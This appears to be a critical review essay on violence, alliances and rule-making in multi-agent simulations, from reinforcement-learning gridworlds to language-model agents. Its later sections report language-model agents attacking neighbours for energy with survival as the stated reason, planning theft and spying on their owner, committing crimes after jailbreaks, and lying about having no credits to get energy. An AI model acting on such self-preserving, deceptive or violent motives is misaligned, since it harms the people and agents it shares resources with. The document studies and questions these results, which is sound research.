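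The average reward can rise without all three agents benefiting. The group could also have fewer deaths by sharing the food than by permanently excluding one agent. The food supply ranges from 2.1 to 2.7 units of health per step. At 2.4, an excluded agent starves about 20 steps after it returns and then stays away for 100, so it dies about once every 120 steps. If all three agents shared the food, they would together lose 0.6 units per step, so their combined 60 units would last 100 steps. If one agent then died slightly before the others, the two survivors could recover fully by the time it came back. The group would have one death every 200 steps, and a different agent could die each time.

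A permanent alliance of two agents wastes food because the pair cannot use all of it when both are at full health. Sharing the food among all three agents would avoid this waste, but each would have to let its health fall almost to zero without attacking. An alliance is safer for its two members, even though it harms the third agent more than it helps them.

### Relatives as allies

Kinship is another possible basis for alliances. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each agent a list of artificial genes and reward it for the success of agents that share them. If h is the fraction of positions at which two agents have the same gene, agent i's reward becomes

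rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σ h(i, j) × rⱼ, summed over every other agent j.

The share h acts as a prosociality weight that differs from pair to pair. If an agent loses c by helping and the other gains b, helping is worthwhile when hb > c. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule and use it to explain how animals can evolve to make sacrifices for relatives.

Rosseau and colleagues tested the reward only in Prisoner's Dilemmas on networks, with no food, movement or death. In one experiment, 64 agents each had a different combination of six genes. Agents could recognise their opponents but not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents who shared more than a fraction c/b of their genes, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the added reward, they all defected. The result is not very surprising, because helping a close enough relative raises an agent's own reward whatever the relative does,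 so those pairs no longer face a dilemma. In a second experiment, agents had to treat all opponents alike, and they cooperated more when most of their opponents were relatives.

For future work, Rosseau and colleagues propose a version of Neural MMO in which agents reproduce, pass on their genes with occasional mutations, and compete for limited food. They describe three types of agent, where A shares 60 percent of its genes with each of B and C, but B and C share only 20 percent with each other. This is possible with ten genes if B differs from A at four positions and C differs from A at four others.

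Suppose an agent that gives away food loses 1 and a hungry neighbour gains 2. Hamilton's rule then favours giving only if h is above 0.5, so A and B help each other, and so do A and C, but B and C do not. Agents willing to share food may still fight. At h = 0.6, the earlier food patch example becomes a game of Chicken, so A would still gain by robbing a peaceful B. At h = 0.2, B and C remain in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

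One of the proposed rewards gives an agent 1 per step while its own type survives, plus h for each other type alive. The table shows what each type would get:

| Types alive | A's reward | B's reward | C's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A and B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| B and C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A only | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If there is food for only two types, B and C each do best in an alliance with A, and A does equally well with either. Rosseau and colleagues suggest that A might mediate between B and C. A might also pick one at random and help it wipe out the other, because A would get 1.6 with one relative left but only 1 if B and C destroyed each other. Nobody has yet tested whether learning agents would do either.

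The choice of reward also affects violence within a type. The reward in the table counts each type once, however many members it has, so killing a relative doesn't directly lower an agent's reward as long as another copy survives. A second proposed reward counts every living copy, so each relative's death lowers the agent's reward.

### Family violence and cannibalism

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried a reward that counts every living copy, in a 50-by-50 gridworld with food, attacks and reproduction. The reward also includes a discounted count of the relatives that outlive the agent. Agents start with 2 units of health, and each attack takes 1. The killer gets half the victim's stored food. Agents can reproduce between the ages of 5 and 40 steps and die of old age after 50.

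In the simpler version, offspring are exact genetic copies, so two agents are either full relatives or unrelated. Abrantes and colleagues describe four stages of learning:

1. Agents learned to survive and to attack any agent they met.
2. They gathered enough food to reproduce. Relatives met more often, and violence within families reached its peak.
3. They learned to recognise relatives, spare them and attack others. Average lifespan reached its peak.
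4. Old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them. Lifespans fell, but the population grew.

The cannibalism makes sense under these rules because agents cannot give food to other adults. If an old agent with 20 units of food dies of old age, the food is lost. If a relative kills it first, the relative gets 10 units, exactly the amount a parent needs to give a newborn. When Abrantes and colleagues blocked attacks within one family during the fourth stage, the family became smaller, whereas blocking them earlier in training made it larger.

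The agents' observations included each neighbour's kinship, so they did not have to work out who their relatives were. Abrantes and colleagues also sped up the main run by rewarding agents for food that their relatives collected. With the original reward, the same four stages appeared less steadily, and families that had fallen behind sometimes caught up and disrupted the others.

Families of exact copies are effectively teams, so this version does not test alliances like the one between A, B and C. A second version had 32 genes and two parents per child, which allowed partial kinship. Agents had to approach unrelated agents to reproduce, although these meetings often led to attacks. They learned to gather in one area when fertile. Rosseau and colleagues argue that these results still do not clearly show alliances that differ from ordinary teams.

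Attacks can serve a partnership in other games too. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021), agents trained under many altered rewards and then under the original ones. In one of the test games, Agar.io, players grow by eating food and smaller players. The agents in one high-scoring pair often attacked each other, but these attacks were sacrifices that helped the pair score more. Agents can also help their kin without a special reward for doing so. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) reports that agents in a large gridworld evolved to feed their relatives when they could tell their own offspring from other infants.

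### Alliances made in words

Language-model agents can propose an alliance before they have gained anything from it. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents live on a grid, where they can give or take energy and leave written notes for others. In one exchange, an agent took energy from another, which took energy in return and threatened further countermeasures. The first agent then moved away to avoid conflict.

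Groups in the same world also claimed authority. One note was an order for all agents to report to a certain place or face "decisive action". Others replied with manifestos for independence, and a later note contained a threat to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. The agents could not kill directly, so to carry out such a threat they would have had to take a victim's energy until the victim starved.

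In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents one or two rounds to exchange messages and health before each round of hunting, robbing or fighting. Each agent inherited a moral type. Zhou and colleagues report a "self-purging effect" among selfish agents, as one would expect if agents that spare nobody cannot keep allies.

Promises can also restrain an aggressive player. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. Each model played 20 games as France against the same six opponents. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 points with it, a gap that could easily have been due to chance. The study attributes the larger lead to o3 being free of obligations it would have agreed to in negotiation.

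## Can threats, territory or common rules keep the peace?

Players in Diplomacy can break their promises. In a gridworld, agents can protect a food supply by force. Defending it matters most when food grows back only if the agents leave some uneaten, because driving others away may then increase the total harvest.

### Shooting to protect a commons

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied this in the game that later became Commons Harvest. Twelve self-interested learners, each with its own network, pick apples on a grid for 1,000 steps. The chance that an apple regrows depends on how many other apples are left within two squares of its place:

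| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

When an agent takes an apple and leaves two instead of three around an empty spot, regrowth there becomes five times slower. That agent gets the whole apple, while all twelve agents share the loss of later ones. Each agent has a beam like the one in Gathering, except that one hit is enough to remove the target for 25 steps.

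Perolat and colleagues tracked the group with four measures, which other researchers have since adopted:

- **Efficiency** is the number of apples that all agents together collect per step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents collect the same number and 1/12 if one of the twelve collects everything.
- **Sustainability** is the average time step at which agents collect their apples. Agents that pick at a steady rate throughout the episode score about 500, while agents that strip the map in the first 400 steps score about 200.
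- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play. To lower it from 12 to 9, agents must land about 120 hits per episode, since each hit removes one agent for 25 steps.

The peace measure doesn't count shots that miss. It would also be high if agents avoided a guarded patch because they had learned to expect a shot, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that agents are showing restraint.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents learned to find apples and almost stopped firing their beams. They then became so good at picking apples that none were left about halfway through an episode, and they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned that shooting a rival when apples are scarce leaves more for the shooter, and they gradually began to shoot when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability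 recovered to slightly above their original levels. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents frequently ran out of apples before the end of the episode.

The shooting helped because it left fewer agents picking at any one time, which gave the apples time to regrow even if no agent chose to pick less. If a hit killed its target, a smaller population would produce the same benefit.

The agents also shot more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues played policies that used the beam against policies that did not. Late in training, a shooter earned more than a non-shooter no matter how many others shot, so each agent had a reason to shoot. Yet the average reward was highest when five agents shot and seven did not.

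In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive the others out and leave enough apples for more to grow. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining area, and the armed agent collected more than they did. An agent that controls a patch has a reason to spare some apples, because it will eat those that grow later. Agents without a territory have less reason to do so, because others can take whatever they leave.

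Walls made territories easier to hold but also made the outcome less equal. When all the agents could shoot and each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if apples grew faster in one region. On maps with more entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage. An agent shut out of a region in this game only earns less, whereas in a survival game it might starve.

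### An aggressor among peaceful neighbours

Territory can also prevent fighting if every agent has its own from the start. In Territory: Rooms, one of the games in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, players begin in separate rooms. They earn rewards by claiming blocks of a resource, and these blocks also serve as walls. A claimed block becomes active after 100 steps and then has a 1 percent chance per step of rewarding its owner. Two shots destroy a block permanently. One shot removes a player for the rest of the episode, and all its blocks become free for others to claim.

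Suppose each payment is worth 1 and a player owns ten active blocks. At step 300 of 1,000, a neighbour breaks in by destroying one block and shoots the owner. The owner loses 0.1 per step for the remaining 700 steps, or 70. If the invader claims the other nine blocks at once, it waits 100 steps and then earns 0.09 per step for 600 steps, or 54. The invader profits, but the two players' combined earnings fall by 16. The invasion also leaves the invader's own room undefended, which gives a third player a reason to move in, so fighting can spread from room to room.

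Peace is easy to learn here, since each player only has to claim the blocks in its own room. But once a population has settled into this arrangement, its agents no longer meet invaders in training. Without practice, they may lose the ability to recognise an attacker and shoot it in time as training continues. A resident that reacts too late is out of the game and cannot retaliate. Such a population would do badly once an aggressor joined it, despite scoring well in training.

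The Melting Pot researchers look for this kind of weakness by testing agents among strangers. They found it most clearly in other games. In a gridworld version of the Stag Hunt, some agents trained on the group's average reward scored about as well as selfish agents during training. Among strangers, they scored closer to agents that act at random, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them. In one test for Commons Harvest, six newcomers that shoot often and overharvest join ten trained residents. As a solution, the researchers suggest that the residents pick sustainably among themselves and shoot newcomers that come too close to a patch.

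### Submitting to a ruler

Agents that guard their own food must always be ready to fight. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that people without a government live in a war of all against all, and can escape it by giving their power to a sovereign who keeps order. Two projects have tried to reproduce this with artificial agents.

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, introduced the Civilization Game. Four agents take turns moving on a four-by-four grid, and each square belongs to the last agent that stepped on it. On its turn, an agent earns 1 point for every square it owns, which represents farming. An agent that invades another's square by stepping onto it gains 10 extra points, and the owner loses 25. Each invasion therefore lowers the agents' combined score by 15 points. Ordinary reinforcement learners kept invading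 each other and did little better than agents moving at random.

Long's sovereign is a set of rules rather than another agent. After every round, the agents vote on whether to defer to it. If at least three of the four vote to defer, all four must stay where they are and farm until the next vote, and each receives a bonus, which Long gives as 10 points in one passage and 15 in another. If the vote fails, those who voted to defer lose 10 points. Long also changed how the agents learn, so that whenever one acts, the others update their own estimates as if they had been in its position.

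Over 250,000 steps, agents with all these changes learned to vote for the sovereign, and invasions fell to zero in three runs. Nobody can invade after a successful vote, so the agents only had to learn to defer, not to restrain themselves. Deferring earned them a bonus at least as large as the reward for an invasion. The sovereign creates these points from nothing, while a ruler in a survival game would have to take food from someone to provide the bonus.

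The comparison with ordinary learners is also uneven. They could vote and receive the bonus too, but Long's program did not let them learn from it. The experiment therefore does not show whether the vote, the bonus or the shared learning caused the difference in results.

Long also estimated empirical payoff matrices from the peaceful and the invading policies. About two thirds of 15 runs gave a Stag Hunt, in which a ruler only has to make peace predictable. In most of the remaining runs, agents could also gain by invading a peaceful neighbour, so a ruler would have to remove that temptation too. The payoff differences were small. In the run that Long reports in full, two peaceful agents earned less than 1 percent more than two invaders.

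In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a ruler can emerge from robbery instead of a vote. The nine agents all run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each starts with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and eats 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, an agent can farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or give something away.

The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the stronger agent is only slightly more likely to win. An agent whose strength is 0.4 higher than its opponent's (two standard deviations in this population) wins about 60 percent of the time. If the victim concedes, it permanently becomes the robber's subordinate and can no longer resist when the superior takes its food or land. In return, the superior is supposed to protect it from others. If a superior later concedes to another agent, all its subordinates come under the new superior too.

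In each of four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler. Dai and colleagues compared behaviour before and after this point in 85 runs with various settings:

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | Under a single ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
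| Accepted trade offers | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Agents mostly replaced robbery with farming. They also offered more trades, but the share of offers accepted did not rise (about 33 percent before and 30 percent after).

The rules make a single ruler likely. No agent can leave a hierarchy, and hierarchies can merge but not split, so the number of independent groups can never rise. The prompts also encourage the early violence. They include an instruction to rob if an agent has less than 1 unit of food, and a statement that a successful robbery raises an agent's social position while farming does not. Hunger is a weak explanation for the early robberies, because a day of farming on 10 units of land yields enough food for five days on average.

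The prompts also influence submission by advising an agent to concede only after losing to the same robber many times. This probably explains why memory mattered so much, since an agent that forgets its defeats has little reason to concede. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, agents that could remember 30 events formed a single hierarchy on day 21. With the shortest memory they tested, this took more than 90 days on average.

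The ruler's contribution is less clear. The agents read in their prompts that a superior will punish outsiders who rob its subordinates, but punishment is not an action they can choose. The agents may have become peaceful because they read that they were safe, or because the new rules left fewer robberies worth attempting.

### Writing laws for a shared fishery

The designers of these two games decided in advance what a ruler could do. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let language-model agents write the rules themselves. Five agents fish in the same lake for up to 12 rounds. After each harvest, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units per round, and it starves and leaves the game if its catch and savings don't cover this. Agents cannot attack each other, but they can pass a law to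 remove a member permanently, which Rehm calls exile.

In each round, the agents discuss the situation and can propose laws written as short computer programs. A law might limit catches, move savings between agents or remove a member. The game tests each proposal on a copy of the current situation, then shows the voters a one-sentence summary and a preview of any immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round.

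Rehm tested eight language models from four companies. In each of three environments, each model played five runs with laws and five without, for a total of 40 runs with laws and 40 without per environment. In two of the environments, the lake's capacity shrinks during the first few rounds. In the harshest, the lake can eventually feed only four agents, a case of fatal scarcity. A run counts as a success if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if the agents have exiled someone.

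| | Abundance | No slack | Fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final capacity of the lake | 100 | 65 | 56 |
| Sustainable catch per round at that capacity | 50 | 32.5 | 28 |
| Need of five agents per round | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Success without laws | 52.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Success with laws | 75.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, 30 of 40 runs succeeded when agents had the power to make laws, compared with 21 of 40 when they did not, a difference of 22.5 percentage points. This could be chance, since the difference is no longer statistically significant after Rehm's correction for six comparisons (p = 0.21). Under fatal scarcity, only one of the 40 runs with laws succeeded.

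Rehm then tried three changes under fatal scarcity:

- **More reasoning.** When the models could reason at length before proposing and voting, the success rate rose to 27.5 percent. All 11 successful runs had reduced the number of agents.
- **A reserve.** When the group began with 100 units in a common treasury, the success rate was also 27.5 percent, but 10 of the 11 successful runs kept all five agents. With a full lake, five agents fall short by 7 units per round, so a reserve of 100 could cover the gap for 14 rounds. The reserve thus removed the fatal scarcity, provided that the agents passed a law to distribute it.
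- **A dictator.** When one agent could enact laws without a vote, the success rate was 15 percent. The game did not allow any law to remove the dictator. Dictators enacted slightly fewer laws per run than majorities did, so the result does not isolate the effect of concentrated power.

### Who votes for a sacrifice?

The agents often proposed exile but seldom agreed to it. Across the three environments, about 17 percent of proposals would have removed someone named in the preview. Only 1.6 percent of these passed, compared with 35 percent of proposed catch limits.

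Under fatal scarcity, removing one agent early would have reduced the group's needs to what a full lake could supply. Yet 91 of the 118 proposals that named victims would have removed two or more. The agents named in these 118 proposals voted for them only 6 percent of the time, and the agents who would have stayed, 18 percent. Only one of the 91 larger removals passed, in the only run that succeeded under fatal scarcity. The agent that proposed this removal had included itself among the four to be removed, and three of those four voted for it.

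Timing may also matter. When the first removal came in the first three rounds, all seven runs succeeded, compared with one of six when it came several rounds later. But groups that acted early may have been doing better anyway.

To find out what influences these votes, Rehm had the models vote in 5,760 ballots on a law that removes one named agent. Some ballots named the voter and others named a peer. The models did not continue playing after they voted, so the results show what they would approve rather than what they would do in a continuing game. They approved their own removal in 4 percent of ballots under abundance, 8 percent when there was no slack and 34 percent under fatal scarcity.

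Under fatal scarcity, adding a short note to the prompt about duty to the community raised approval of the voter's own removal to 91 percent, while a note telling agents to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Averaged over all conditions, the duty note raised support for removing oneself by 36 percentage points but support for removing a peer by only 6. The self-interest note made agents more willing to remove a peer and less willing to be removed themselves.

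Support for a law also depended on when it removed an agent and what the preview showed. Rehm adapted a law from one of the games so that it removed an agent either at once or in a later round. When the preview named an immediate victim, 8 percent of votes were in favour, compared with 55 percent when the removal came later and the preview did not show it. Two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes on the delayed version, so most had noticed what the law would do. Leaving out the name made less difference than the delay. In a follow-up test, 15 percent of votes favoured an immediate removal that the preview described only as "1 agent".

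Agents in the ballots expressed ethical concern more than 90 percent of the time, whichever note they received. But a warning that the exiled agent would not survive lowered support for removing a peer by only 10 percentage points. Support fell by 28 points when voters were told that exile required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided.

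## Do language-model agents kill for food?

Agents in Rehm's fishery could remove a member only by passing a law. On Masumori and Ikegami's grid, a language-model agent can kill a neighbour by writing the neighbour's number on the "Attack" line of a reply. Some models did so, and Masumori and Ikegami argue that this reveals a survival instinct learned from human writing.

In the longest runs, up to 60 agents lived on the grid for 1,000 steps. Food grew back, and an agent could use 150 units of energy to produce an offspring. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agents tended to attack more when they shared less. GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce, shared little and did not attack.

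The attackers in these runs could have looked for food instead, and they may have had a motive other than hunger. Agents could reproduce only while there were fewer than 60 of them, and the prompt included this rule. Once there were 60, killing a neighbour made room for an offspring. Masumori and Ikegami do not report whether the attackers were short of energy.

### Two agents and no food

To study extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side on a grid without food, each with 20 units of energy. That is enough to survive for about 20 steps, or up to about 40 for an agent that immediately kills the other. In a second set of trials, they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. The table shows the share of trials in which an agent attacked or gave energy away.

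| Model | Attack, usual prompt | Gift, usual prompt | Attack, "game" prompt | Gift, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
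| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some agents announced their attacks beforehand. One wrote, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." This agent had noted that the other agent had already attacked it. Either an attack does not always kill, contrary to the rules in the prompt, or the model misread its situation.

In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died. Searching was reasonable, since the agents could see only the cells around them and did not know from the prompt that the rest of the grid was empty. The gifts from Claude 3.5 Haiku could not save anyone either, because they shortened the giver's life by as much as they lengthened the recipient's.

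All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and prompt. The averages in the same table support this. With the "game" prompt, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 2.83 gifts per trial, with a standard deviation of 6.94. One trial with 17 gifts and five with none would produce these figures.

GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials. With so few trials, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 percent to nearly 100 percent. The zero rates are uncertain too, because a model that attacks in 30 percent of trials has a 12 percent chance of never attacking in six. The evidence is somewhat better for the five models that never attacked with either prompt, since each had 12 trials.

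An attack rate per trial also looks more dramatic than a rate per decision. If both agents stay put, they write about 40 replies in total before they starve. If each reply had a 4.4 percent chance of containing an attack, the chance of at least one attack in the trial would be 1 − 0.956⁴⁰, or about 83 percent. The real chance per reply probably rises as energy runs low, but a model can reach GPT-4o's rate without attacking in most of its replies.

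### The effect of calling it a game

GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the usual prompt, but in one of six when an added sentence told GPT-4o it was playing a game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest, based on this drop, that its aggression reflects a survival instinct rather than strategic play.

The opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. Killing in a game harms nobody, so a model that tends to protect itself but has learned not to hurt others might attack more when told it is in a game. The added sentence could also have changed which behavior the model treats as appropriate for a player. GPT-4o-mini never shared under the usual prompt, but it shared in half of the trials when the sentence was added.

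The size of the effect is uncertain as well. If the sentence made no difference to GPT-4o, a gap at least as large as five against one would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either prompt.

The published results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are contradictory. Masumori and Ikegami's table shows attacks in half of the trials with the usual prompt and none with the "game" prompt, a drop like the one for GPT-4o. But their discussion of framing says this model attacked only with the "game" prompt. Elsewhere they give 50 percent for both Gemini models with the usual prompt, so the table is probably correct. Only three models attacked at all, so this result affects whether the "game" prompt seems to reduce attacks by aggressive models in general or only by GPT-4o.

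### Is it a survival instinct?

Masumori and Ikegami's explanation is that people's writing about decisions, resources and conflict reflects a wish to survive, and that models absorb this reasoning when they learn to predict text. In support of this view, some agents gave survival as their reason for attacking, even though they had no reward and no instruction to stay alive.

However, the prompt included the idea of killing for energy, and every reply had a line to fill in for an attack. The word "kill" apparently did not cause the attacks, since other wordings led to similar behaviour. But Masumori and Ikegami do not report a version that left out the energy gain, which would show whether a starving agent would attack for energy without being given the idea. The prompt alone cannot explain the attacks, because all eight models received it and five never attacked in the two-agent trials.

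The trials also tested only extreme scarcity, in which both agents would have died if neither attacked. An agent that kills under these conditions might still share when there is enough food for two. The longer runs with food are better evidence on this point, and in those runs GPT-4o both shared and attacked.

If the models had a general survival instinct, they should also avoid danger. Masumori and Ikegami tested this by telling an agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version and crossed a poison zone in the other, where the prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would soon die. The table compares how often agents followed the instruction with how often they attacked in the trials without food.

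| Model | Trials with an attack | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, poisoned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

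Only GPT-4o behaved in both tests as though it put survival first. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed in half of the trials without food but walked into the poison every time. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but never attacked. The two tests therefore do not seem to measure the same trait.

Agents that refused to enter the poison might have stopped because they foresaw that the task was impossible, rather than to preserve themselves. The models that always obeyed got about 7 steps north on the poisoned path, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, presumably because the poison killed them before they reached the treasure.

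Masumori and Ikegami also count reproduction as survival-oriented behaviour. In a run with GPT-4o-mini alone, where agents could not attack or share, they reproduced without being told to, and the population grew exponentially. But producing an offspring uses 150 units of the parent's energy, enough to keep the parent alive for 150 steps. Agents acting mainly to keep themselves alive would have little reason to reproduce.

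The results don't support the paper's claim that larger models are more aggressive, either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although they are larger than GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Masumori and Ikegami used model versions mostly from late 2024 to mid-2025, which the companies have since replaced with much more capable models. Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the two-agent trials on newer models, so the rates apply to an older generation.

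### A robot among hungry humans

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put more pressure on the model in *Survival Games* and saw less violence. A robot and two simulated humans are trapped in an isolated town, each with 15 units of food and no way to get more. An agent that eats less than 3 units a day loses one health point for each missing unit, and it dies when its health reaches zero. A language model controls the robot, which the prompt describes as the loyal servant of one of the humans. According to the table of results, GPT-4o controls the humans, but Chen and colleagues elsewhere describe them as following fixed rules.

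Unlike Masumori and Ikegami's agents, the robot is told that avoiding death is always its top priority. It is also told that it could get food by robbing or stealing from others if it set morality aside. Chen and colleagues ran three games with each of five models, and another language model searched the records for wrongdoing.

No robot killed, injured or stole from anyone in these games. DeepSeek-R1 had the most violations, averaging 4.3 per game, of which 3.7 were spying. In one case, the robot watched its owner while "looking for opportunities to secure extra food". DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.7 violations and OpenAI's o4-mini 0.3, while GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo had none.

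The robots had little reason to steal, because they died with plenty of food left. Each had enough for five days of full meals. Depending on the model, they lived 1.3 to 3.3 days on average and left 8 to 12 units uneaten. A robot can eat only one unit per meal, so it needs three meals a day, but in an example daily plan from Chen and colleagues it eats only dinner. These deaths reflect bad planning rather than a shortage of food. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o left almost the same amount, so the leftovers give little support to the conclusion that DeepSeek models hoard while OpenAI models show restraint.

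Real need changed the behaviour of at least one model. Chen and colleagues gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other human 100, and collected ten plans for the first day. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, including 17 thefts. Those from o4-mini contained two thefts, and those from DeepSeek-V3 contained no violations. Adding a prompt about ethics eliminated all the violations. Chen and colleagues did not let the robots carry out the plans.

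In further games, Chen and colleagues used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They also made the game feed any starving agent that still had food. Each model then committed 181 to 244 violations, including 8 to 19 thefts, compared with none in games without the jailbreak. Agents still didn't kill one another, and there was only one act of physical harm. Chen and colleagues describe these figures as averages, but all are whole numbers, so each may come from a single game.

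Other experiments suggest that the stated goal matters. In *The Energy Society* (2026), where agents use up a limited budget by generating text, changing the goal from competition to cooperation led agents to donate to others that had run out, sometimes deactivating themselves as a result. Survival Arena, the gridworld in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), is closer to Masumori and Ikegami's approach, since its prompt doesn't advise agents on how to behave.

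### Ten agents in a town

Emergence AI, an American company that develops AI agents for businesses, built a larger world in which agents live for weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools. Agents lose energy constantly and die when it runs out. They recharge by spending credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on grants.

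Agents can also give credits away, steal up to 10 at a time, punch or threaten one another, and set fire to buildings. The prompts forbid theft and violence, but no authority punishes either. A punch cannot kill. An agent dies only if it runs out of energy or if at least 70 percent of the agents vote to remove it.

Emergence AI set up five worlds with ten agents each and planned to run them for 15 days. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime totals in the table come from the company's first report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the shares of actions come from Akkil and colleagues.

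| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Crimes as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within about 4 days | 183 | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 | 0.4% |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model |

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from the company's prompts and records, and conclude in *Guardrails Between Agents* that the original agents apparently died from lack of energy rather than crime. Every agent died in the GPT-5-mini world, which had only two crimes, while nobody died in the Gemini world, which had by far the most. Readers could easily assume that the agents in the Grok world killed one another, because Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, mentions that world's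 crimes and its extinction together.

In the rebuilt town, some agents starved with credits left because they stopped recharging. Hyland-Wood and colleagues saw the same pattern in Emergence AI's records. Chen and colleagues' robots also failed to use what they had. Theft may still have contributed to some deaths by leaving victims unable to recharge.

Most crimes did nothing to help the criminal survive. Of the 237 crimes in the mixed world that Akkil and colleagues break down by agent, 158 were violence, 55 were arson and 24 were theft, the only type that could bring in credits for energy. The prompts explain these crimes better than hunger does. Agents have a need called Influence. The prompt lists punching and intimidating others as ways to satisfy it, along with hugging and kissing, and then adds that violence is criminal. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Influence had no effect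 in the original world.

Agents also used lies instead of violence to get energy. In the Claude world, which had no crime, agents told others that they had no credits and would shut down without help, when records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false claims there, compared with 7 in the mixed world, 4 in the Grok world and 3 in the Gemini world. A claim sent to five agents counts five times, so there were far fewer separate incidents.

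### How much depends on the model?

Each row of the table describes a single run, so the large differences between the worlds could partly reflect variation between runs. Emergence AI ran every world several times but does not say how many, and it published one run of each that it considered representative. It reports that the general outcome was the same each time, although the figures varied. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe the study as one run per world. In three runs of their own version under identical rules, each lasting three simulated days, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33 and survivors from 2 to 7.

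The published counts are also inconsistent. Emergence AI's first report lists 352 crimes in the mixed world, while the later paper lists 237. For one agent, Flora, the paper gives 28 acts of arson in a table and 56 in a description of the same run. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is safest, and note that they used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

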